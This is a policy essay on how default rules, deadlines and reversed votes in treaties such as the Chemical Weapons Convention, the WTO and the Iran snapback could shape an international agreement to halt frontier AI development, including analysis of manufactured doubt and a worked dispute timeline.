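The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the strongest rules against blocking. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection", a short-notice search of any site in another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. A council member that abstains, stays away or cannot get instructions from its capital in time therefore helps the inspection go ahead.

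The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has the opposite rule. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council will have to approve an inspection within 96 hours, so the accused state needs only 22 members to vote no, abstain or be absent to block it.

Once an inspection under the test-ban treaty begins, however, the default changes. The inspectors must report on their progress within 25 days, and they continue unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to stop them. They need majority approval to drill for samples. A treaty can thus have different defaults for different stages, depending on how intrusive each is.

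No country has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997, even though the treaty's voting rule favors inspection. A government that requested one would have to accuse another country publicly and might have to reveal its intelligence sources. If the inspectors found nothing, it would be embarrassed, and the accused country could demand an inspection in return. The United States has accused Russia and others of breaking the treaty but has not requested an inspection. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

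### Trade rulings and the missing judges

Until 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, because adopting a ruling required consensus. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, members now adopt a ruling within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it. Because rejection requires the winning government's agreement, members have never rejected a ruling.

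But the WTO still needs ordinary consensus to appoint the judges of its Appellate Body. The United States began blocking appointments in the 2010s, and by December 2019 there were too few judges to hear a new appeal. The last judge left in November 2020. A losing government can now appeal to a body with no members, and the WTO cannot adopt the ruling while the appeal is pending, so the ruling has no legal effect. Governments have done this more than twenty times. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute appeal system, but it covers only disputes among its members.

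Both Democratic and Republican administrations complained that the judges had invented obligations members never accepted and had ignored a 90-day limit on appeals. Many trade lawyers think at least some of the criticism was fair. Under the reversed rule, members also had almost no way to correct a ruling they thought mistaken. The United States blocked the one decision it still could, which disabled the appeals system for everyone.

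Opponents can also block appointments under the chemicals treaties. In 2025 two countries blocked the Eastern European candidates for seats on several expert bodies. The president of one conference was about to put her ruling on the nominations to a vote when Russia asked for a quorum check. Too few delegations were present, and the seats stayed empty.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a deal to limit the country's nuclear program. Restoring them by an ordinary vote if Iran broke the deal would have been hard, because any permanent member could veto the resolution. The council therefore agreed on a procedure known as snapback. If a participant in the deal reported serious violations, the council would have 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. Otherwise the sanctions would return automatically.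 Adopting the resolution would take nine of fifteen votes and no veto, so a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto it, and Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to prevent this.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on August 28, 2025. On September 19 a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also received four, and the sanctions returned on the night of September 27.

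Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They argue that the three European countries had broken the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, so their complaint was invalid and the arrangement expired in October 2025. That position is convenient for two of Iran's most important partners, but this kind of argument is not absurd. In 2020 the United States tried to restore the same sanctions two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the council's 15 members denied that it had the right. The text of a reversed vote can determine whether a measure takes legal effect, but sanctions also depend on other countries applying them.

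| Procedure | What happens by default | What it takes to prevent that |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Convention listing | The chemical stays off the list | Agreement of all parties |
| Stockholm Convention listing | The chemical stays off the list | Three quarters of votes cast, if consensus fails |
| Test-ban treaty inspection | No inspection | 30 of 51 votes within 96 hours |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 votes within 12 hours |
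| WTO ruling, if nobody appeals | The ruling takes effect | Agreement of all members within 60 days |
| UN sanctions on Iran | The sanctions return | Nine of 15 votes and no veto within 30 days |

### A ban that takes effect if the regulator is late

National laws can also set a default that takes effect automatically if a deadline is missed. In 1976 the US Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste, but without such a default. The agency did not finish its main standards for landfills until 1982.

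Congress set a stricter schedule in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. The EPA had to decide how companies must treat each listed waste before putting it in or on the ground. If the agency had not set a standard for a waste by May 8, 1990, the law banned all land disposal of that waste. American lawyers call such a provision a hammer.

The hammer changed what companies stood to gain from delay. Under the 1976 law, a company that buried untreated waste saved money every month the EPA was late, so it had reason to dispute the agency's data and ask for more time. Under the 1984 law, a late standard meant a complete ban, while even a strict standard let the company dispose of treated waste. Companies could still argue for lenient standards, but they now had good reason to supply data and help the agency finish. The EPA signed the last major rule on the day of the deadline.

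The law also set a weaker default for two earlier groups of wastes, due in 1988 and 1989. If the EPA missed those deadlines, companies could still send the wastes to landfills that met certain technical requirements, provided they certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA left many of those wastes without standards until the 1990 deadline approached. This suggests that the threat of a full ban was more effective, although the agency also had more time and practice by then.

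Speed had a drawback, since a federal court threw out parts of the 1990 rule two years later. The law also let the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country did not have enough treatment plants. Without that option, some factories would have had nowhere to send their waste. A hammer cannot ensure a good decision, because a regulator can meet any deadline by setting a weak standard.

### Voting on an AI halt

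The chemical weapons record adds to the case for starting an AI halt as soon as the panel reports. If a member state had to request the halt first, each state might wait for another to make the accusation. Once the halt began, the decision body could have a week to cancel it by a three-quarters vote, with the developer's home government excluded.

In a body of 20 members, that would leave 19 voters, and 15 of them would have to vote to cancel the halt. Any five who disagreed, abstained or failed to attend would keep it in place. If the halt needed a three-quarters vote in favor, any five could prevent it, and under consensus a single member could.

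Five governments that wanted to hold back a rival country's leading developer could abuse this power by refusing to cancel a clearly mistaken halt, though only the panel's finding could start one. Excluding every government with an interest would not work either, because so many countries invest in AI companies, host their data centers or compete with them that few voters might be left.

A deadline can also give developers a reason to cooperate with the panel. If development had to stop whenever the panel missed its deadline, the developer would want to hand over its records quickly, much as waste companies wanted the EPA to finish. But the developer would then suffer for delays the panel had caused. The agreement could instead require a halt for a late report only if the developer had withheld something the panel asked for. Otherwise, the developer would only be barred from making the system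 more capable until the report arrived. The parties would probably argue about whose fault the delay was, so on the first day the panel would have to list everything it needed.

Like the panel's budget, appointments and quorums need default rules. Otherwise, opponents who can no longer vote a decision down will block it by leaving seats empty or denying a quorum. Panel members could stay in office until replaced, and a deputy could fill any empty seat. A halt should remain in force during an appeal, and if the appeal body could not assemble within a fixed time, the original decision should stand. That last rule alone would have prevented governments from defeating WTO rulings by appealing to a court with no members.

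No wording in the agreement can make an unwilling government recognize a halt. The agreement could name an official whose written notice would establish that a halt had begun, which would leave less room for arguments like the one Russia and China make about Iran. It could also require the other members to stop selling chips and computing services to a developer that ignored the notice. Cutting off sales would work without the cooperation of the developer's home government, but only if the developer depended on foreign suppliers.

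### When the panel is wrong

A panel's mistake takes effect at once under a reversed vote, whereas under consensus it does little damage unless every government believes it. If the panel examines 20 safe systems a year and wrongly finds that 10% of them have crossed the threshold, it will start about two mistaken halts a year. Most will probably last until the panel corrects itself, because few governments will be sure enough of the error to vote against the experts.

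The Stockholm Convention shows how such a mistake can happen. In 2023 its parties agreed to eliminate UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The airline industry had told the expert committee that it was already switching to alternatives for certain tapes and adhesives. The industry was wrong, and the chemical turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft. In 2025 the parties reopened the listing and allowed an exemption, which they had never done before. Many of them worried that companies would now ignore the experts and ask for exemptions years later.

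Two years would be far too long to correct a mistaken AI halt, because the developer could lose its customers and staff to competitors in the meantime. The panel should therefore be able to lift a halt as soon as new evidence justifies it, without waiting for governments to meet. The rules could also require the panel to review every halt after, say, 30 days, and end the halt unless the panel confirmed its finding. But the developer could then try to keep the panel from finishing its review in time. If the panel is late because the developer withheld evidence, the halt should continue.

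The test-ban treaty's mixed defaults suggest a compromise in which the first 30 days of a halt could be automatic, but a majority of member states would have to approve anything longer. This would limit the harm from a mistaken halt, but it would also return some power to governments that wanted the halt to end. That might be acceptable in a fast-moving dispute, since the panel could use the 30 days to run more tests while development was paused. It would be much less acceptable if the danger were likely to last for years and supporters of the halt had to assemble a new majority every month.

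### When powerful states stay out

The United States and China have the most capable AI industries, and either might refuse to join an agreement under which it could be outvoted. The nuclear test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

The voting rule does not seem to explain this, however. All three countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it makes inspections easier to start than the test-ban treaty does. They may have found it easier to join because their militaries valued chemical weapons less than nuclear ones. Leading AI systems are valuable to companies, armies and governments, so the nuclear comparison is more worrying.

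Powerful countries have also accepted reversed votes when they expected the rule to work mainly against others. The United States wanted a WTO system in which losing governments could not block rulings, then disabled the appeals body after losing important cases. Russia and China agreed in 2015 to a procedure that kept them from protecting Iran with a veto, then rejected the result when others used it. An AI agreement would face a similar difficulty, because the country with the most advanced systems would usually reach each threshold first and so would find the rule less attractive than its rivals would.

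A member could also leave after a halt began. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country withdraw on 90 days' notice. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and keep a departing member bound by any halt already in force. A government could ignore both rules, but that would be an open breach, and the other members could respond by cutting off its access to chips, computing services and their markets.

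Requiring consensus would make the agreement much easier to join, because no government could be forced to accept a halt it opposed. But the agreement would fail when a powerful government wanted its developer to continue. The leading AI countries might find a short automatic halt, with a majority vote for anything longer, more acceptable than a permanent reversed vote. This would protect other countries only if the leading countries expected to lose more by ignoring the initial 30-day halt than they would gain from another month of development.

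## Telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt

Deadlines, shifted burdens of proof and reversed votes all leave less time for people who object, and some of those people will be right. Limiting only the objections judged to be manufactured might protect the people who are right, but people can also call an objection manufactured to avoid answering it.

Michael Siegel, a public health researcher, testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. He also criticized anti-smoking groups for making misleading claims about the immediate effects of secondhand smoke on the heart. Siegel writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that other campaigners then accused him of taking tobacco money, and that a tobacco policy email list expelled him. People who want to halt an AI system could dismiss sound criticism of their tests in the same way.

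### Baum's forecast, eight years later

In the 2018 paper where he distinguished intellectual from politicized skepticism, Seth Baum also asked whether companies might use doubts about superintelligence the way tobacco companies had used doubts about cancer. He saw little sign of it yet. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and they mostly did not attack the people who were worried. One skeptic apologized for having quoted a comparison between a worried philosopher and Donald Trump.

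Baum thought this could change if regulation came to threaten large profits. He also expected such doubt to be unusually effective, because many of the best-placed experts work for the companies and it is hard to test what a future technology would do.

Large sums are now at stake. In 2018 Baum could not tell how profitable advanced AI would be. Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The Associated Press reported that the company went public that November in the largest initial public offering on record.

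There are organized campaigns too. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly called for a pause, and posts attacking AI safety advocates multiplied almost immediately. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 tweets, collected using keyword searches and AI tools, into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety groups, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticized METR, or argued that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-affiliated political groups such as Leading the Future.

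Tyler Johnston is a party to this argument because he founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the February complaint against OpenAI. Finding attacks on AI safety by searching for them doesn't show that they were coordinated. A burst of attacks after a resignation thread with 173 million views could be coordinated or simply a reaction to big news. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the opposite message, and that some of the heaviest posting came from commentators with no known industry ties.

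Little of this is manufactured doubt in the strict sense, because people who insult a movement or praise liability law aren't disputing evidence of harm. The attacks on METR come closest, since METR produces such evidence. But Gyges, who worries that oversight of Anthropic is too weak, also questioned METR's independence, and that complaint isn't wrong just because people who oppose all oversight repeat it.

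The clearest change since 2018 is in how people treat those who warn about AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Baum was therefore right about the money, the campaigns and the attacks, but less right about who would raise the doubts. He focused mainly on the corporations developing AI, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are now issuing warnings, while investors and political groups supply much of the skepticism. Baum did allow that a company might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

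### The charge that developers exaggerate the danger

Many critics think that is what has happened. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* asks almost the same question as Johnston, but about the other side. The critics suspect developers of advertising their products' power, distracting the public from harms AI already causes, or seeking rules that only large companies can meet. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

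Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's method. Cigarette makers answered evidence of present harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives talk about catastrophes that have not happened. In March 2023, while European governments were negotiating the AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them stopped work. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the developers' warnings about extinction and praising voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.

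The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril has no equivalent of the tobacco memos and thinks it unlikely that the executives planned this together. The AI Act also passed in 2024 with its rules on present harms, plus extra duties for the makers of the most powerful models. That would be unexpected if the diversion had succeeded, though Kayser-Bril points out that the Commission's president later pushed to weaken the law.

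Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the focus on existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that "are already used to kill people", ABC News reports. Her complaint can be true even if the future danger is real.

Karpf believes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, means what he says, but he objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing that Amodei wants the government to require of its rivals. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." This charge is harder to answer than an accusation of lying, because Amodei's sincerity doesn't refute it. It is also less damaging to the proposals, since a rule that one developer already follows may still be a good rule.

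Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He gives three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

He begins with experts outside the companies, who he says are as worried as those inside. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some employees have also given up a lot to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

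This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence that outsiders are *just as* worried, because the survey figure covers all respondents without separating the two groups. Many academics have also taken industry money, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of Alexander's main examples of an independent expert, worked at Google until he left to give his warning.

The second argument is that the heads of AI companies were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. By 2017 he was hoping to get rival developers to cooperate on safety. He was very unlikely to have been preparing to sell a chatbot already. But Karpf never doubted Amodei's sincerity, and people who are sincerely afraid can still favor rules that benefit them.

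People who fear dangerous AI can also build it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under this plan, careful companies would develop dangerous AI as fast as they could, then use their lead over careless rivals to make it safe. A developer following the plan would fully believe in the danger and still have a strong reason to resist a halt.

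Alexander's third argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", is the weakest. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone does invite regulation, but companies sometimes follow bad plans, and a warning that hurts the industry may still help one company in it. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that developers seemed to be seeking public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to ABC News. Both would help a company about to sell shares.

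Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that companies invented the danger, but not the claim that some developers profit from how they describe it. The charges of manufactured doubt and self-serving alarm can both be true, because an investment firm can pay for doubt about AI risk while a developer gains from belief in it. Both charges could even apply to the same person. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, and in November 2026 he joined Sam Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may oppose only laws he considers badly designed.

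An assessment panel should not read much into a developer's general warnings about AI. A developer that gives them has conceded nothing about its own latest system, and may dispute that system's test results as hard as a company that thinks AI risk is nonsense.

### Attempts to define harmful dissent

Philosophers of science have tried to define harmful dissent without relying on motive. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, start from an American think tank's offer of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth assessment. The offer looks corrupt, but it is hard to say why, because scientists often set out to get a particular result, and many want money or fame as well as the truth. Research done purely for political or financial reasons would be suspect, but outsiders can rarely prove that a scientist had no other reason,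 and some climate skeptics sincerely believe what they say.

Biddle and Leuschner therefore look at what dissent does to other scientists. Dissent can force them to answer the same bad objections repeatedly, or make them afraid to state strong conclusions. In 2005, after two critics had published a flawed attack on a well-known graph of past temperatures, the chairman of a congressional committee demanded that Michael Mann and the graph's other authors hand over their funding sources, computer code and much else. Mann said that replying took a great deal of time and required legal advice. A review by the National Academy of Sciences later supported the graph.

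On their account, dissent from a hypothesis harms knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- The research reduces the risk of a false alarm, which would hurt producers, by increasing the risk of a missed danger, which would hurt the public.
- Those two risks fall largely on different people.

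Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, fits the account. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link to harm, while no industry-funded study did. Some industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. Toxicologists' standards called for animals that respond to such substances.

Almost any developer's objection to a halt would meet three of the account's conditions. Missing a dangerous system could be disastrous, the objection protects the developer from a false alarm, and the public would bear much of the harm if the developer were wrong. The judgment would then depend on whether the objection violated established standards, and AI testing has few of those. For example, experts have not settled how many attempts a fair test requires. An agreement that set such standards in advance would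 make the account far more useful.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any definition will work. According to Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, they point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that vaccines are safe threaten drug companies' profits, so their dissent does not meet Biddle and Leuschner's third condition. These cases do not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that their conditions were sufficient, but an account that misses such harmful dissent has limited use. Scientists also disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, because one group may see a signal where another sees noise.

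A simpler test based on financial interests does no better. According to Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt*, such a test would exclude Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and a former IPCC chair with investments in alternative energy.

In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann also argue that the usual remedies for bad dissent can make matters worse. Their earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, calls targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous", and they think trust matters more. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki turned to scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, and Furman puts the avoidable deaths at 330,000. Silencing the deniers would have done little to remove his suspicion. Similarly, a panel that refused to hear a government's objections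 to an AI halt would give that government a reason to reject the panel's finding.

Honest doubters can also be intimidated, which Biddle and Leuschner's account of frightened scientists leaves out. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, reports that people in AI policy discussions apologize for sounding like skeptics before they raise a concern. He is a skeptic himself but does not think the people worried about AI risk are "cynics and frauds". If doubters already hold back, a panel that can punish bad dissent would also discourage good dissent.

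Miller still thinks a revised definition can work. One of his conditions forbids researchers to choose a standard of evidence they know is likely to rule out an unwelcome result. He describes an industry researcher who fed ladybugs genetically modified corn and found almost all had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe, an error people can recognize without knowing the researcher's motive.

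### Judging conduct instead of motive

A panel could ask similar questions about anyone who disputes a finding:

1. Has the objector said what result would change its mind?
2. Has it shared the data behind the objection?
3. Does it apply the same standard to evidence it likes?
4. If the result it asked for arrives, does it accept it?

Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, considered two related tests and judged both unsuccessful: whether dissenters respond to criticism, and whether they share some standards with their opponents. The obvious difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether a response is good enough, and the two sides will disagree about that too.

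Steven Pinker's objections to predictions of AI catastrophe are a useful test case. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who does not develop AI. In 2018, Baum named him as a possible case of politicized skepticism but said his motives were undocumented.

Pinker does fairly well on the first question. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a public debate but accepted the value of bets on "verifiable predictions", and he has made forecasts that could be proved wrong. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome GPT-3's failures at simple problems, and that in 2023 he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". His broader argument is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This is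 harder to test, because no single test result would refute it.

The question about data hardly applies, since Pinker argues mostly from public material. His record on equal standards is mixed. Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25% to 30%, and *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". That complaint is fair, since the number has little data behind it. But Pinker also calls most of the catastrophe scenarios "preposterous", which is a probability estimate without a number.

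Pinker does worst on the last question. GPT-4 solved the simple problems that GPT-3 had failed, later models went much further, and he still rejects most of the scenarios. However, this account comes from Alexander, his opponent. The failed forecasts were also about what AI could do. Pinker has long argued separately that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, and he could be right about that even if he was wrong about AI's abilities.

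Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's paid adviser, would have scored about the same as the professor, who had no product to protect. Kehoe never defined the hazard he wanted proved, and forty years later he was as confident as ever. The four questions are therefore more useful for detecting stubbornness than manufactured doubt. A well-advised company might pass all four by asking for a result it never expected to see.

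Using the questions to exclude objections would therefore be a mistake, even if they worked better than this. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objections are manufactured, and that 80% of these fail the questions, but so do 30% of the honest ones. The panel would exclude 16 manufactured objections and 24 honest ones. It could still use the answers to decide how much weight to give an objection. Someone who said in advance what result would settle the matter, and then accepted that result, deserves a closer hearing next time.

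### The same limits for every objector

An agreement can remove the need to judge sincerity by setting the same deadline for all objectors and the same disclosure rules for everyone, while leaving them free to argue whatever they like. The panel would answer each distinct objection once, in writing, and refer back to that answer if someone repeated the objection without new evidence. This would spare the panel the repeated replies that wore down the climate scientists.

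Disclosure should cover developers, competitors, member states and campaigners for a halt. Each would say who had paid for its work and what it stood to gain, and would give the panel its data. But the congressional letters of 2005 show that a demand for disclosure can be harassment. So only the panel should be able to ask for material, and it should ask everyone for the items on the same published list. An employee who reports a hidden test result should be able to give their name only to the panel.

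The panel would have to consider an objection even from a source it distrusted. The tobacco industry funded sound research on asbestos, and a rule against distrusted sources would have excluded that research. Panel members persuaded by an objection could dissent in a minority report, as *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends for expert committees.

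Equal deadlines would still favor the developer, whose engineers know the system, over an outside scientist who has just heard of it. The panel could reduce this advantage by giving outsiders the panel's test results on the first day, except any that would be dangerous to release. Freedom to raise any objection would also let a party overwhelm the panel, especially now that AI can write thousands of plausible objections. The agreement would need to limit the total length of each party's submissions, and groups with the same main funder would have to share one allowance. Otherwise a developer could get around the limit by paying several groups to object separately.

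## How long a halt can be delayed: a worked dispute under two sets of rules

Researchers have drafted several agreements to halt or limit AI development, most of which cap the computing power that developers may use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Under a cap, governments could still disagree about whether a developer had exceeded it or whether a system below it had become dangerous.

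### What the draft agreements provide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to develop. Governments that disagreed about how the treaty applied would have to consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The article on disputes sets no deadline, appoints nobody to establish the facts, and includes no procedure for when talks fail. Governments would review the cap at least once a year and later negotiate over an agency to verify compliance.

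*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that relies on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They would test large models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. An institute "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But governments should make sure that development pauses if the institute determines that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institute. If the results are inconclusive, the institute has reached neither conclusion, and a developer that wanted to continue would rely on the second rule. Institutes may also be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, in which case other governments would depend on results from a government with a stake in the outcome.

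Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Their draft is much more detailed, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it only as an example of what governments could sign. A technical body would establish the facts, and an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A government concerned about another member would notify that member and the council. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the first government could ask the council to adjudicate.

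| Step in the MIRI draft | Deadline | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The other government responds to the concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify | It must respond anyway |
| The council rules on a violation | None | No ruling |
| The council approves an inspection | None, but inspectors get access within 24 hours of approval | No inspection |
| The technical body pauses a training run | None | Either country can veto the pause |
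| The technical body tightens a cap in an emergency | Takes effect at once | The change lapses after 30 days at the latest |
| Inspectors approve a new run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Before training starts | The run cannot start |

The five days for clarification are half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but the council then has no deadline for ruling. Rulings presumably need consensus, as the council's other active decisions do, and the draft does not exclude a member whose own developer is under suspicion. The United States could therefore block a ruling against an American company, and China could do the same for a Chinese one.

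The draft is stricter about training that has not begun. Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and the technical body may refuse a run if it does not get enough access to the data. Because the run cannot start without approval, a developer gains nothing by prolonging a dispute over it.

A government tired of waiting could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, and the council would review them. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling first because the response times are short, but that is hard to expect of a government that does not know when, or whether, the ruling will come.

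Disputes can also arise over when to lift the limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He proposes a five-year agreement under which a new organization would draft conditions for relaxing a cap on computing power. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

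### When disputing pays

A developer that expects to lose a dispute still gains by starting one if

*v* × *T* > *c* + *q* × *F*

- *v* is what each extra day of development is worth to the developer, in revenue, research or a lead over competitors.
- *T* is the number of days by which the dispute postpones the halt.
- *c* is the cost of the dispute, including lawyers, retests, staff time and damage to the developer's reputation.
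- *q* is the chance that the dispute leads to a penalty.
- *F* is the size of that penalty, in the same currency as *v* and *c*.

Suppose that a day of development is worth $5 million, the dispute costs $20 million, and the developer faces a 20% chance of a $500 million penalty. The expected cost of disputing is then $120 million, so the developer profits if the dispute delays the halt by more than 24 days. These figures are invented, and a leading developer might value a day far more highly. At $50 million a day, it would profit from a delay of three days.

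The condition leaves out the chance that the objection succeeds. A developer that honestly thinks the testers are wrong may have good reason to object, to avoid a mistaken halt, even if it gains nothing from the delay itself. A penalty for losing would discourage that developer too. Penalizing specific conduct, such as withholding records, would be fairer.

Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, model a different way to profit from uncertainty. In their model, an industry can pay for evidence that its activity is harmless, and citizens wrongly give this evidence the same weight as independent science. The government is well-meaning but populist, in the sense that it chooses the policy citizens believe is best for them, even if they have been misled. The industry pays for evidence as long as the milder regulation it gets is worth the cost. In the published version, the industry's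 best strategy is to pay for evidence up to some point and then stop.

Both approaches assume that a company pays to create doubt when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. But the industry in Bramoullé and Orset's model has to change what people believe, while a developer seeking delay only has to keep the procedure going, even if nobody believes its objections. Better public information would therefore weaken the industry in their model but might not shorten a dispute over a halt. Their model is more relevant to the final vote, since governments that answer to misled citizens may vote against a halt whatever the panel reports.

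### The same dispute under two charters

The following dispute is invented, and the length of each step is illustrative. An agreement requires a halt when a system can do the work of an AI research team without human help. On day 0, outside testers report that a developer's new system can do this. They are right, but the developer wants to continue, and training goes on during the dispute. If the developer accepted the finding, the halt would begin at once.

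Under an open-ended charter, there are no deadlines, the developer runs any retests itself, and the decision body needs consensus to order a halt.

| Days | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | The developer asks how the testers worked and questions what counts as a research team | 14 days |
| 14–59 | It repeats the tests with simpler tools and reports that the system failed | 45 days |
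| 59–80 | The panel asks for full records, argues about trade secrets and gets a summary | 21 days |
| 80–110 | The developer repeats the tests with better tools, and the system succeeds | 30 days |
| 110–131 | The panel writes its report and answers comments | 21 days |
| 131–152 | The decision body arranges a meeting, where the developer's government objects | 21 days |
| 152–180 | The government drops its objection at a second meeting, and the halt begins | 28 days |

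The halt takes 180 days to begin, although nobody has lied and the developer could defend each request individually. Even this outcome is optimistic, because the developer's government could have blocked the halt indefinitely by objecting at the second meeting and every later one, as governments have done over chrysotile asbestos.

A fixed-deadline charter uses rules proposed in earlier sections. Outside testers run the retests, the panel counts missing results against the developer, and the halt begins when the panel reports unless governments vote to cancel the halt.

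| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The panel gives all parties the test results and lists the records it needs |
| 3 | The developer must have stated all its objections, including any about wording |
| 10 | The developer must have handed over the records, or the panel presumes that they are unfavorable |
| 14 | The outside testers finish their retests, and the interpreters rule on the wording |
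| 21 | The panel reports that the system has crossed the threshold, and the halt begins |
| 28 | The time for a three-quarters vote to cancel the halt runs out |

Under the fixed-deadline charter, development continues for 21 days, 159 fewer than under the open-ended one, because training is already stopped during the last week. At $5 million a day, the developer gains $105 million from the dispute under the fixed-deadline charter and $900 million under the open-ended one. Disputing carries costs and expected penalties of $120 million, so it is profitable only under the open-ended charter.

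The next table starts from the open-ended charter and adds one rule at a time.

| Rule added | Days until the halt | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 0 |
| Adverse inference after 10 days | 169 | 11 |
| Reversed vote | 131 | 49 |
| Outside retests, finished in 14 days | 119 | 61 |
| 21-day deadline for the panel's report | 70 | 110 |
| All four | 21 | 159 |

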